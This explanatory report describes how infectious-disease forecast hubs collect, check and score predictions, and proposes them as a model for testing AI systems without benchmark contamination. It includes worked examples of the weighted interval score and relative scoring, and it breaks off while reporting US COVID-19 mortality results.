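# Forecast Hubs as a Model for Testing AI Capabilities Without Contamination

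## What is a forecast hub, and what is wrong with static AI benchmarks?

A forecast hub is an ongoing project that collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and on one schedule, and scores them together. Epidemiologists run most of the well-known ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent a hub in the United States weekly predictions of how many deaths each state would report over the coming weeks, and anyone could later compare them with the reported numbers. No team could look up the answers, because those numbers did not exist when the predictions were submitted.

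By contrast, researchers mostly test AI systems on questions whose answers they already have. This is convenient, but those answers tend to end up in the systems' training data.

### Static benchmarks and contamination

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items with fixed answers that developers reuse for each new model. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval of short programming exercises. Such tests are cheap to run, and two models released a year apart can be tested on the same questions. But developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet, where benchmark items also appear. Test items or their answers can therefore end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can get an item right by reproducing the answer, so the score no longer shows whether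 the model could have worked it out.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, is a well-documented case. Each task is based on a real bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One report was about Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login function queried the database even when it received no username. A programmer fixed this by adding a check that makes the function stop early, and both the report and the fix stayed online, where anyone could read or collect them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company gave its model GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and part of the report's title, and asked for the rest. GPT-5.2 wrote out the added check exactly, with the right file and function.

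Other companies' models did much the same. OpenAI had one model question three others about every task in the benchmark, and all three (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the human fix or word-for-word details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only an identifier. Such recall helps most when the test is unfair. One task's hidden checks demanded a new parameter with a particular name that the bug report never required, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it already associated the name with a later Django release. A capable programmer without that memory could well have failed. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, so it stopped reporting the scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It has since estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's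 tasks are broken, which is a separate problem from contamination.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately planted benchmark items in training data, and the models memorised and exploited them. Long enough training on plenty of fresh text could shrink the resulting gain in scores or even reverse it, so finding a test item in the training data does not show how much it changed the model's score.

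*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides an unusually direct measurement of benchmark leakage in four public base models, which have been through the bulk training on text but not the later tuning that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model tends to continue with more questions in the same style, and the researchers checked whether these matched other items in the benchmark. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, with none of it in the input.

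Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. After a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, it continued with the next problems in the test set, in order, with worked solutions. In one HumanEval item, it reproduced the original's typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

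The adjustment behind that last figure is surely too harsh, because it marks every leaked item wrong, as if the model could not have solved any of them unaided. On GSM8K it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.21 to 17.21, but only about 20% of the items could still earn points, so the model must have got roughly 86% of those right. It may be good at school arithmetic, or it may have memorised many of those items too without the probe detecting it. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations. Contamination does lasting damage because, once the answers are in the training data, nobody can calculate the score the model would have had without them.

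One remedy is to keep the tests secret. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, though it admits that they take a lot of resources. Another remedy is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Testing before the answer exists

In a prospective evaluation, participants submit their answers before the outcome exists or is known to any of them. A retrospective evaluation uses past cases whose outcomes are already known.

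Early tests of AI forecasters asked about past events, but only those whose outcomes were settled after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2023. The answer became final on 1 January 2024, so the question looks fair for a model whose cutoff falls before the end of 2023. But stated cutoffs are usually estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Each new generation of models also makes the old questions useless. Developers have a financial stake in the results, which gives them reason not to look too hard for problems.

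Testing models on events that have not happened yet prevents contamination. Training data contain only documents that exist when the model is trained, so they cannot include the outcomes, even if the developer gathered the data carelessly or badly wants a good score. Nobody has to trust a company's account of what data it used. A model can still use what it learned about the past, such as how often similar events have occurred, but that is a large part of forecasting skill.

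The guarantee against contamination is strongest when the outcome does not yet exist, but hubs have sometimes collected forecasts of events that had already happened and had not yet been reported. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh et al., 2019) describes US influenza forecasts made in week 52 from doctors' reports for week 50, which came out in week 51. The "one week ahead" forecast was therefore for week 51, which was already over, though its count had not been published. Such a test is still prospective, but it relies on no participant having seen the figures early.

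Epidemiologists preferred prospective tests for reasons unrelated to language models. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) wrote that retrospective forecasting "often leads to overly optimistic conclusions about performance". A study of past data can imitate the delays and gaps that forecasters faced at the time, but in their view some advantage of hindsight remains. For example, a modeller who knows that a second wave came will tend to build a model that allows for second waves.

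### Where forecast hubs came from

Forecast hubs began because nobody could compare existing forecasts. In the early 2010s American researchers had plenty of influenza models, but according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the results from most of them came out months or years late, covered different quantities and used different measures of success. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, responded with a contest for the 2013–14 season, which became the yearly FluSight challenge. Nine teams entered 13 forecasts in the first contest, and only one forecast put the season's peak within a week of the right date, according to *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*.

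A dengue contest followed in 2015. Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues (2019), in *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*, compared 16 teams on eight seasons in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. The evaluation was retrospective because all eight seasons were over, but the organisers withheld data for the last four until the teams had finalised their models. A 2015 Ebola challenge used simulated outbreaks because the real epidemic had ended in most places before the contest began, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. Of these early contests, only the influenza one required teams to forecast real events that had not yet happened.

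The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in early April 2020 as a partnership between the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. For the first month, its staff downloaded forecasts that teams had posted online and converted them to a common format; from May, the teams had to do this themselves. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 3 May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, with time stamps showing when each forecast became public. A German and Polish hub began its evaluation in October 2020 with 13 teams and a plan it had deposited publicly in advance. The European hub started in March 2021 and covered 32 countries (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). Forecast hubs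 have remained in use since the emergency, and *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) counts nearly two dozen that share one set of software tools.

*Collaborative hubs* (Reich, Lessler and colleagues, 2022), written in part by people who ran the COVID-19 hubs, lists three aims for them: to give partners such as health agencies useful information in real time, to give modellers feedback by encouraging them to develop, evaluate and compare their models, and to foster a community that works in the open. The feedback is probably the most interesting part for AI testing. When many models answer the same questions at once, organisers can see whether one approach failed or the whole field did. The US hub's combined forecast and many of the models in it were inaccurate for cases and hospitalisations around the winter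 peak of early 2021, and again when the Delta and Omicron variants began to spread rapidly, errors that a team working alone might have blamed on its own code.

Hubs can do this only for forecasts in the strict sense. Some modelling projects instead produce scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated conditions, such as half the population taking a vaccine. These conditions rarely come true exactly as written, so the projections are hard to judge objectively, as Reich and colleagues point out. Much writing about the future of AI is also conditional and is hard to score for the same reason.

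### Why forecasters state probabilities

Hubs generally ask for probabilistic forecasts, which give a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single best guess. In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that an influenza season peaks in week 1, 70% in week 2 and 20% in week 3. A hospital manager can use these probabilities to plan in ways that "week 2" alone does not allow. Ordinary error measures record only how far the guess was from the outcome, not how sure the forecaster was.

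A single outcome can seldom show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 20% chance and it rains, that may just be the one day in five. But many forecasts can be checked together, because it should rain on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance. Forecasters call this agreement between forecast probabilities and how often events happen calibration.

The scoring rule also has to reward honest forecasts, and some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. Suppose a hub penalizes each forecast by the gap between the stated probability and what happened, and a forecaster believes that each of ten events has a 70% chance. If the belief is right, seven events happen and three do not. Saying 70% every time gives a penalty of 30 points on each of the seven and 70 on each of the three, for a total of 420. Saying 100% every time gives no penalty on the seven and 100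 points on each of the three, for a total of 300.

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. It penalizes confident mistakes disproportionately, which removes the incentive to misreport but cannot make anyone a good forecaster. The Brier score that Karger and colleagues use for AI forecasters and the logarithmic score used in the dengue contest are both proper. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens earns an infinitely bad score. Many dengue forecasts did this, and Johansson and colleagues had to replace the zeros with 0.001 before they could compute the overall scores.

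### Two uses in AI

People may want to bring this design to AI for either of two purposes. One is to measure what AI systems can do. A system submits answers, which are later scored against real outcomes, and a bad score counts against the system. ForecastBench works this way, with a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks.

The other is scoring predictions about AI progress, such as how well the best model will do on some test by the end of next year. Here AI is the subject of the forecast, the forecasters may well be people, and a bad score counts against the forecaster. Waiting for the outcome still helps, because it stops anyone from adjusting a prediction afterwards, but it doesn't fix flaws in the measure being forecast. In the summer of 2025, someone could have correctly forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would be 80.9% the following February, and still have predicted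 a number that OpenAI no longer accepts as a measure of progress in coding.

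## How does a forecast hub run an evaluation from week to week?

Most forecast hubs repeat the same cycle, usually once a week. The organisers publish the latest data, teams send in forecasts by a deadline, software checks the files and stores them publicly, and the organisers combine the forecasts and later score them. Kerr and colleagues call each submission period a round. FluSight, the CDC's influenza hub, is a convenient example because its rules and submissions are public.

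### The target, the data and the deadline

In the 2025–26 season, FluSight ran from 15 October to 20 May. Its main target was the weekly number of people admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed influenza in each US state, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. The season's instructions, CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, define the week as Sunday to Saturday and name the single federal dataset of hospital reports used for the count.

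Naming the dataset matters more than one might expect. During the pandemic, Johns Hopkins University, USAFacts and the New York Times published slightly different US counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The rules of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub made the Johns Hopkins count the decisive one, so nobody could later pick whichever count suited a favourite model. (The rule could not stop Johns Hopkins from correcting its own figures afterwards.)

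A hub's data source can also stop reporting. In October and November 2025, a US government shutdown paused the emergency-department data behind most of the forecasts at the Flu MetroCast Hub, which covers metropolitan areas. The organisers announced that if the shutdown was still under way at their first deadline, 19 November, they would accept forecasts only for New York City and start the others once the data resumed.

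At FluSight, the CDC released new admissions data each Wednesday, covering the week that had ended the previous Saturday. Teams had until 11 p.m. Eastern Time that day to submit forecasts for the current week, which was already half over, and the next three. They could also submit an estimate for the week just ended, but the CDC did not score it because that week's data came out on the day of the deadline. The CDC still encouraged teams to submit these estimates because they can help reveal calibration problems.

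The deadline keeps out later information and gives the teams roughly the same data to work from. Not every hub enforces the day strictly. The European COVID-19 hub's guidance, *Targets and horizons*, warned teams that submitting on a day other than Monday put them at a disadvantage, but the organisers accepted such forecasts and planned to monitor whether timing affected quality. Holidays can also shift a deadline. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, which the agency has run since 2024, moved one to Monday 29 December 2025. That round's "current" week had ended on Saturday the 27th, so part of each forecast covered days that were already over.

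### What a team submits

A submission is a table in which each row holds a prediction or part of one. The four rows below, adapted from an example by Kerr and colleagues, are part of a forecast for Massachusetts in November 2022. They come from FluSight's baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that serves as a comparison for every other entry.

| reference_date | location | horizon | target_end_date | target | output_type | output_type_id | value |
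|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-11-19 | 25 | 0 | 2022-11-19 | wk inc flu hosp | quantile | 0.05 | 22 |
| 2022-11-19 | 25 | 0 | 2022-11-19 | wk inc flu hosp | quantile | 0.1 | 31 |
| 2022-11-19 | 25 | 0 | 2022-11-19 | wk inc flu hosp | quantile | 0.25 | 45 |
| 2022-11-19 | 25 | 0 | 2022-11-19 | wk inc flu hosp | quantile | 0.5 | 51 |

The reference date identifies the round. Under FluSight's current rules it is the Saturday after the deadline, so a file with this date would be due on Wednesday 16 November. The target is an abbreviation for new influenza hospital admissions per week, and location 25 is the official US code for Massachusetts. The target end date is the last day of the week being forecast, and the horizon is the number of weeks from the reference date to that day. Here the horizon is 0, so the two dates are the same. A row with horizon 2 would have a target end date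 of 3 December.

The last three columns contain the forecast. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. The first row gives a 5% chance of 22 admissions or fewer, and the last gives a 50% chance of 51 or fewer, which makes 51 the median. A complete forecast continues above the median in the same way. The US COVID-19 hub required 23 quantiles for most targets, from 0.01 to 0.99. A FluSight file with 23 quantiles for each of four weeks and 53 locations has 4,876 rows. For COVID-19 cases, which teams could also forecast for more than 3,000 counties, the hub required only seven quantiles.

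The same columns can hold other kinds of forecast. FluSight also collects forecasts of whether admissions will show a large increase, an increase, stability, a decrease or a large decrease. For this target, the second-to-last column contains a category's name and the last column contains its probability.

Teams may also submit samples, which are simulated courses of the epidemic over several weeks. FluSight asks for exactly 100 per location, and rows from the same simulation share an identifier. A hospital can use samples to estimate the chance that admissions will stay above its capacity for three weeks running, by counting the simulations in which this happens. It could not work this out from separate quantiles for each week, because they do not show whether a bad first week tends to precede a bad second one.

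These rules allow software to match each prediction with the outcome and with every other team's prediction of the same quantity. They also exclude forecasts too vague to be proved wrong, such as "a difficult few weeks ahead".

### Checks, late files and withdrawn forecasts

Teams upload their files to GitHub, where software checks the file name and contents. Hubverse's *Model output*, part of the documentation for the shared hub software, gives two examples: a predicted number of cases may not exceed the local population, and the probabilities of a set of categories must add up to 1. The US COVID-19 hub also required the forecast date in each file to be the day of submission or the day before, which made it hard to backdate a forecast. At the CDC's current COVID-19 hub, a file enters the archive automatically if it passes every check and comes from an account the team has registered. Staff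 still review each new model by hand.

A forecast can pass these checks and still make little sense. At the German-Polish hub, teams predicted both next week's deaths and the total number of deaths by the end of that week. The two forecasts should differ only by the number of deaths so far, but Bracher and colleagues found that some teams' forecasts were inconsistent, and the submission system did not require consistency.

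Cramer and colleagues describe the US COVID-19 hub as a "public, independent registration system" for forecasts because its files are public and time-stamped. Many teams published their forecasts nowhere else. Teams sometimes updated their files, so from February 2021 the organisers also marked the exact version of the archive they used for each week's combined forecast.

The reliability of an archive like this depends on its rules for late and altered files. The US COVID-19 hub refused late forecasts, including those delayed by technical problems or changes to a model, with two exceptions. A new team could add older forecasts if public records showed that it had made them in real time, and an existing team could replace a file that contained a bug if it confirmed that it had used only data available at the original date. The second exception relied partly on the team's word. The German-Polish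 hub was more lenient. Its deadline was Tuesday at 3 p.m., but it accepted late files until Wednesday, and occasionally later if there were technical problems. It published a record of the delays.

Without a rule against it, a team could also submit many bold forecasts and quietly delete those that started to look wrong. From April 2021, the US hub required every updated file to include all the rows of the earlier version. A team could withdraw a prediction by replacing its value with a blank marker, but the original stayed in the archive, where evaluators could find it.

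### The combined forecast and the outcome

After the deadline, the organisers combine the forecasts of several models into a single forecast, called an ensemble. At the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States, teams submitted by Monday evening, and the ensemble was online by Tuesday morning. The organisers also passed the individual forecasts to the CDC.

A common way to build the ensemble is to take the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. If three models have medians of 40, 51 and 90 admissions, the ensemble's median is 51. If a mistake turns the 90 into 900, the ensemble's median is still 51, whereas an average would jump from about 60 to 330. The organisers repeat this for every quantile, week and location. At the US hub, they then submitted the ensemble as its own file, which went through the same checks as the teams' files.

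On FluSight's current timetable, the first count for a week ending on Saturday 19 November would appear the following Wednesday, and the count for the last week in the same file would appear three weeks after that. The hub software stores outcomes in nearly the same format as forecasts, as if someone who knew the answer had submitted a file. In the Massachusetts example, the outcome was 79 admissions, and the baseline's median forecast was 51. If the baseline's forecast was symmetric around 51, its 95% quantile was about 80, so the outcome fell just inside its 90% prediction interval.

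The baseline's median was 51 for all four weeks. Baselines like this generally assume that future counts will match the latest one. The US COVID-19 hub's baseline, for example, used the most recent value as its best guess and derived its uncertainty from past week-to-week changes. Such a forecast takes almost no work to make, so a model that cannot beat it adds little to last week's report. The comparison also helps when an epidemic is barely changing, because even a poor model can then have small errors, but so will the baseline.

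### How much do hubs fix in advance?

Time stamps prevent teams from rewriting their forecasts, but once the organisers have seen the outcomes, they could still score the forecasts using the measure, weeks or data source that makes a favoured model look best. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having the organisers publish their evaluation plan before the first result is known.

Bracher and colleagues publicly registered the study protocol for the German-Polish hub on 8 October 2020, and teams submitted the first forecasts on 12 October. The evaluation period ran until 19 December. Teams forecast weekly and cumulative confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The organisers chose the weighted interval score, which scores forecasts given as a median and prediction intervals, as their main measure. They also committed to a primary data source, one baseline, the median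 as their main method of combining forecasts, and a penalty for missing entries to discourage teams from skipping difficult weeks.

When the organisers made these choices, the hub had been collecting forecasts since the summer, and they favoured the median partly because of early results from the United States. But they committed themselves before anyone knew how the autumn would turn out, and a large second wave hit both countries that season.

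The organisers had named daily data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's disease agency, as their primary source, but the ECDC stopped publishing it on 14 December, a few days before the study ended. For the final week they used figures from the German and Polish authorities, which had agreed with the ECDC's until then. They also added two baselines during the study because they decided they needed comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. In most weeks, the preregistered ensemble included one of these later additions, a standard statistical model.

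By autumn the organisers had concluded that case forecasts more than two weeks ahead depended too heavily on restrictions that governments had not yet announced. They removed the three- and four-week forecasts from the default view on their website and put the results in a supplement. This was reasonable, but it also moved some unflattering results out of the main paper, since almost no model usefully beat the baseline on cases beyond the first week or two. The organisers still had to publish those results because the protocol had listed all four forecast horizons.

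The organisers could also use their judgement to exclude a forecast from the ensemble if it looked implausible, for example because its numbers were far too large or its uncertainty was close to zero. They recorded these decisions in a public file. When they later recalculated the ensembles with the late and excluded forecasts included, the scores changed only slightly. Teams could revise their models during the study, and some overhauled them. A good score was therefore evidence about a team and how it worked that autumn, and only indirectly about any particular version of its model.

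Most hubs settle the targets, format, deadlines and data source before a season starts but don't register a full analysis plan. The hubverse's guide for organisers, *Using the modeling hub*, lists what a hub's instructions should cover, including the source of truth, validation, retractions and late submissions, but the list doesn't include a scoring plan.

FluSight fixes somewhat more than that. Under its instructions, for instance, a change of fewer than ten admissions counts as "stable", and the CDC will not score peak-week forecasts if two weeks tie for the highest count. But every target is optional. For earlier seasons, CDC's *Flusight forecast data* asked teams to use their best judgement about which targets to submit each week. Letting teams choose makes sense if the aim is to give health officials useful forecasts, but it makes the teams harder to compare.

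A hub with a new kind of target may be unable to make a complete plan at first. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a hub that estimates how common each variant of the COVID-19 virus currently is, before all the sequencing data are in. Its organisers had to work out how to define the target, what format to request and which measures to use. A key reason for setting up the hub was to find useful ways to evaluate such estimates.

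A "preregistered" hub may only record forecasts before the outcome is known, as nearly all hubs do, or it may also commit in advance to a way of judging them, which is much rarer. A public archive partly makes up for the lack of a judging plan, because anyone who distrusts the organisers' choice of score can calculate another. The archive helps less if the two scores disagree and nobody said beforehand which one should count.

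### Who runs hubs, and why teams take part

By March 2026 there were 31 hubs, including hubs for developing models and for training, according to *modelimportance* (2026). Health agencies and university groups run most of the public ones. The CDC's Influenza Division coordinates FluSight, and California's health department has a hub for West Nile virus. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Heidelberg ran the German-Polish hub. The European COVID-19 hub was an ECDC initiative supported by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, according to LSHTM's *Forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe*. The research group Epiforecasts built it with an ECDC grant, according to the group's *covid19 forecast hub europe*.

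The forecasting seems to depend on many separate funders. Sherratt and colleagues list the Wellcome Trust, the US National Institutes of Health, several government ministries, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Google among the funders of the European hub and its teams.

Besides feedback on their models, teams get contact with other modellers. The German-Polish hub held video conferences where teams discussed methods and results. In the United States, the CDC used individual forecasts as well as the ensemble in its official communications, so a small research group's work could reach health officials. Joining the US COVID-19 hub was fairly easy because a team only had to use the right format, briefly describe its methods and specify a licence for its forecasts. It did not have to share its code. The German-Polish organisers also collected and converted, with permission, forecasts that some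 teams were already publishing on their own websites.

Recruiting enough teams can still be difficult. Kerr and colleagues cite research suggesting that an ensemble needs at least four models to perform reliably against a baseline, and they warn that poorer countries may lack the expertise or money to produce that many.

The people who run hubs often enter forecasts themselves. Epiforecasts had two models in the German-Polish study, and the University of Massachusetts laboratory that ran the US COVID-19 hub submits forecasts to FluSight. Anyone worried about favouritism can download the forecasts and outcomes and recalculate the scores.

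## How are the forecasts scored, and what did the scores show?

Teams in a hub submit ranges as well as best guesses, so the score has to measure both. Most epidemic hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS). *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the field's "de facto standard". The WIS is a single number in the units of the forecast, such as hospital admissions, and a lower score is better.

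### From one interval to the WIS

The early influenza and dengue contests used the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome. A hub that collects quantiles doesn't have that probability. If the outcome is above a team's 99% quantile, the organisers know only that the team gave a 1% chance to all values above that quantile. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score prediction intervals instead.

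A central 90% prediction interval runs from a team's 5% quantile to its 95% quantile, so the team is giving the outcome a 90% chance of falling inside. Call the lower end $l$, the upper end $u$ and the outcome $y$, and let $\alpha$ be the probability left outside, here 0.1. The interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the interval, so teams can't score well by predicting a range as wide as zero to a million. The other two terms penalize outcomes below or above the interval, and the penalty grows with the size of the miss. The multiplier $2/\alpha$ is 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval, because outcomes should rarely fall outside a 90% interval.

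The WIS combines the scores of $K$ such intervals with the distance between the outcome and the median, $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha/2$ cancels the multiplier $2/\alpha$, so each interval adds to the score a fraction of its width plus the distance by which the outcome missed it.

Suppose one team forecasts a median of 100 hospital admissions, with a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 60 to 150. Another team has the same median but is less sure, with intervals of 70 to 140 and 40 to 200. The hospitals then admit 160 people.

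| Part of the score | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance from the median | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × 40 + 40 = 50 | 0.25 × 70 + 20 = 37.5 |
| 90% interval | 0.05 × 90 + 10 = 14.5 | 0.05 × 160 + 0 = 8 |
| Sum | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 37.8 | 30.2 |

If the hospitals had admitted exactly 100 people, there would be no misses and only the widths would count. The narrow forecast would score (10 + 4.5) / 2.5 = 5.8, and the wide one (17.5 + 8) / 2.5 = 10.2.

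The wider intervals make the score 4.4 points worse when the median is exactly right and 7.6 points better when the outcome is 160. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the wide forecast would have the better expected score if 160 had more than about a 37% chance. A third team might submit just "100", with no uncertainty. Its WIS would equal its absolute error, which is 0 in one case and 60 in the other, so its expected score would be better than the narrow forecast's only if 160 had less than about a one-in-five chance. Under the WIS, more confident forecasts score better on average only if they are right often enough. Like the Brier and logarithmic scores, the WIS is proper.

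Hubs that collect 23 quantiles use the median and 11 intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. With that many intervals, the WIS comes very close to the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for forecasts that give a full probability distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compared the two scores on 26 influenza models from the 2016–17 season and found almost perfect agreement.

The WIS and the logarithmic score can rank two bad forecasts differently. In another of their examples, one forecast of hospital beds centres on 60 and a second, more confident one centres on 80, but patients need 190. The first forecast has the better logarithmic score, because its longer tail made 190 slightly more probable. The second has the better WIS, because its quantiles were closer to 190. It scores 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (figures from a *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues,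 2022). A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had far too few beds under either forecast, but it would have had 128 under the second and only 118 under the first.

This makes the WIS fairly lenient towards forecasts that give almost no probability to what then happens. Two of the influenza models from 2016–17 did comparatively well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because their central estimates were good but their tails were much too thin. Bracher, Ray and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single very wrong forecast would do serious harm. Until 2018–19 the CDC used a variant of the logarithmic score that also gave credit for probability placed near the right answer. Health officials found the variant easier to interpret, but it was not proper, so teams could score better by misreporting their beliefs.

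### Coverage

A simpler check on a team's uncertainty is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside its intervals. A well-calibrated team's 50% intervals should contain about half the outcomes, and its 95% intervals about 95% of them. Lower coverage means the team was overconfident.

Good coverage alone proves little, since anyone can get it with very wide intervals. In Bracher and colleagues' German-Polish study, a standard statistical model had some of the best coverage, but its intervals were so wide that its WIS was mediocre. It still seems to have helped the ensemble by offsetting the other models' overly narrow intervals. Coverage also doesn't measure how far outcomes fall outside the intervals. One model of US COVID-19 deaths had better coverage than most, with 87% of outcomes inside its 95% intervals, but the worst WIS relative to the baseline.

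### Comparing teams that forecast different things

Teams join late, skip weeks or cover only some states. This makes a plain average of their scores misleading, because the WIS tends to be higher when the counts are higher. A team could get a low average just by forecasting small states in weeks with low counts.

Most US and European evaluations deal with this by calculating a relative WIS, and Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, describe the steps. The evaluators take each pair of models and keep only the forecasts that both made, for the same places, weeks and horizons. They divide one model's mean WIS on those shared forecasts by the other's. For each model, they then take the geometric mean of its ratios with all $M$ models, which means multiplying the ratios together and taking the $M$th root. Finally, they divide the result by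 the baseline's:

$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\text{mean WIS of } i}{\text{mean WIS of } j}\right)^{1/M} \qquad \text{relative WIS of } i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline's relative WIS is 1 by definition, and a model with a lower value did better than the baseline. A geometric mean suits ratios because a model that is twice as good as one competitor and half as good as another gets an average of 1.

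In the invented example below, half the weeks are quiet and half are busy, and model B submits forecasts only in the quiet ones.

| Model | Mean WIS, quiet weeks | Mean WIS, busy weeks | Plain average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 8 | 35 | 21.5 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 9 | none | 9 | 0.87 |

On the plain average, B looks more than twice as good as A, although A beat it in every week they shared. The relative WIS correctly ranks A ahead of B. A's ratios are 1 with itself, 8/9 with B and 21.5/30 with the baseline, and their geometric mean is 0.86. Dividing that by the baseline's geometric mean, 1.16, gives A a relative WIS of 0.74. B scored 10% better than the baseline in the weeks it entered, but its relative WIS shows an advantage of 13%. The second figure is higher because A's results suggest that the baseline was harder to beat in quiet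 weeks, and the method partly adjusts for that.

The German-Polish organisers had set a harsher rule in their protocol. They gave a team that missed a forecast the worst score that any other team got for the same target. Under this rule, B would receive the baseline's 50 for each busy week, and its average would rise to 29.5, barely better than the baseline. The organisers also left out the results of any model that missed more than a third of its forecasts, so they would not have reported B. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public forecasting contest with a milder rule, which filled each gap with the median score of that week's other participants.

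The relative WIS corrects for how hard the forecasts were for everyone, but not for a team that skips weeks when its own model is struggling. In data from the European hub, Becker and colleagues found that models of COVID-19 deaths were slightly more likely to drop out the week after poor results. The worst-score rule removes the incentive to skip a week, but it also penalizes a team whose computer broke down. Which rule is better probably depends on how much the participants care about their ranking, and a company testing a commercial product would care more than most university groups.

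Evaluators must also decide whether errors in large outbreaks should count for more. They do on the ordinary scale, because a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur has a far larger error than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. Bracher, Ray and colleagues think this extra weight is right for public health. Evaluators can instead take logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring, which makes those two errors about equal.

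The choice of scale can change which forecast scores better. In a UK contest from May to August 2021, volunteers and experts forecast COVID-19 cases. Bosse and colleagues compared their combined forecast with the European hub's ensemble. Two weeks ahead, the humans' WIS was 5% worse than the ensemble's on the ordinary scale but 9% better on the logarithmic scale. The ensemble tended to predict fewer cases, which helped it on the ordinary scale because forecasts that were too high around the July peak dominated the average. With only 13 weeks of data and such small differences, neither side clearly won. The choice of scale made little difference for influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found the same five models at the top on both scales.

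### Deaths in the United States

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known hub evaluation. It compared 28 models' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, in 55 locations (the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole). Each model had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks. The 28 included the hub's baseline and its ensemble, which for most of the period was the median of all eligible forecasts.

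Across the 50 states, the ensemble had the lowest relative WIS, 0.61, meaning its error was 39% smaller than the baseline's after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts. Two individual models came close, with 0.63 and 0.64. Of the 28 models, 18 scored below 1, three of them barely (0.98 or 0.99). The other 10 did no better than the baseline, which assumes that next week will look like last week. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

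Most teams were overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, but three models had 95% intervals that contained fewer than 35%.

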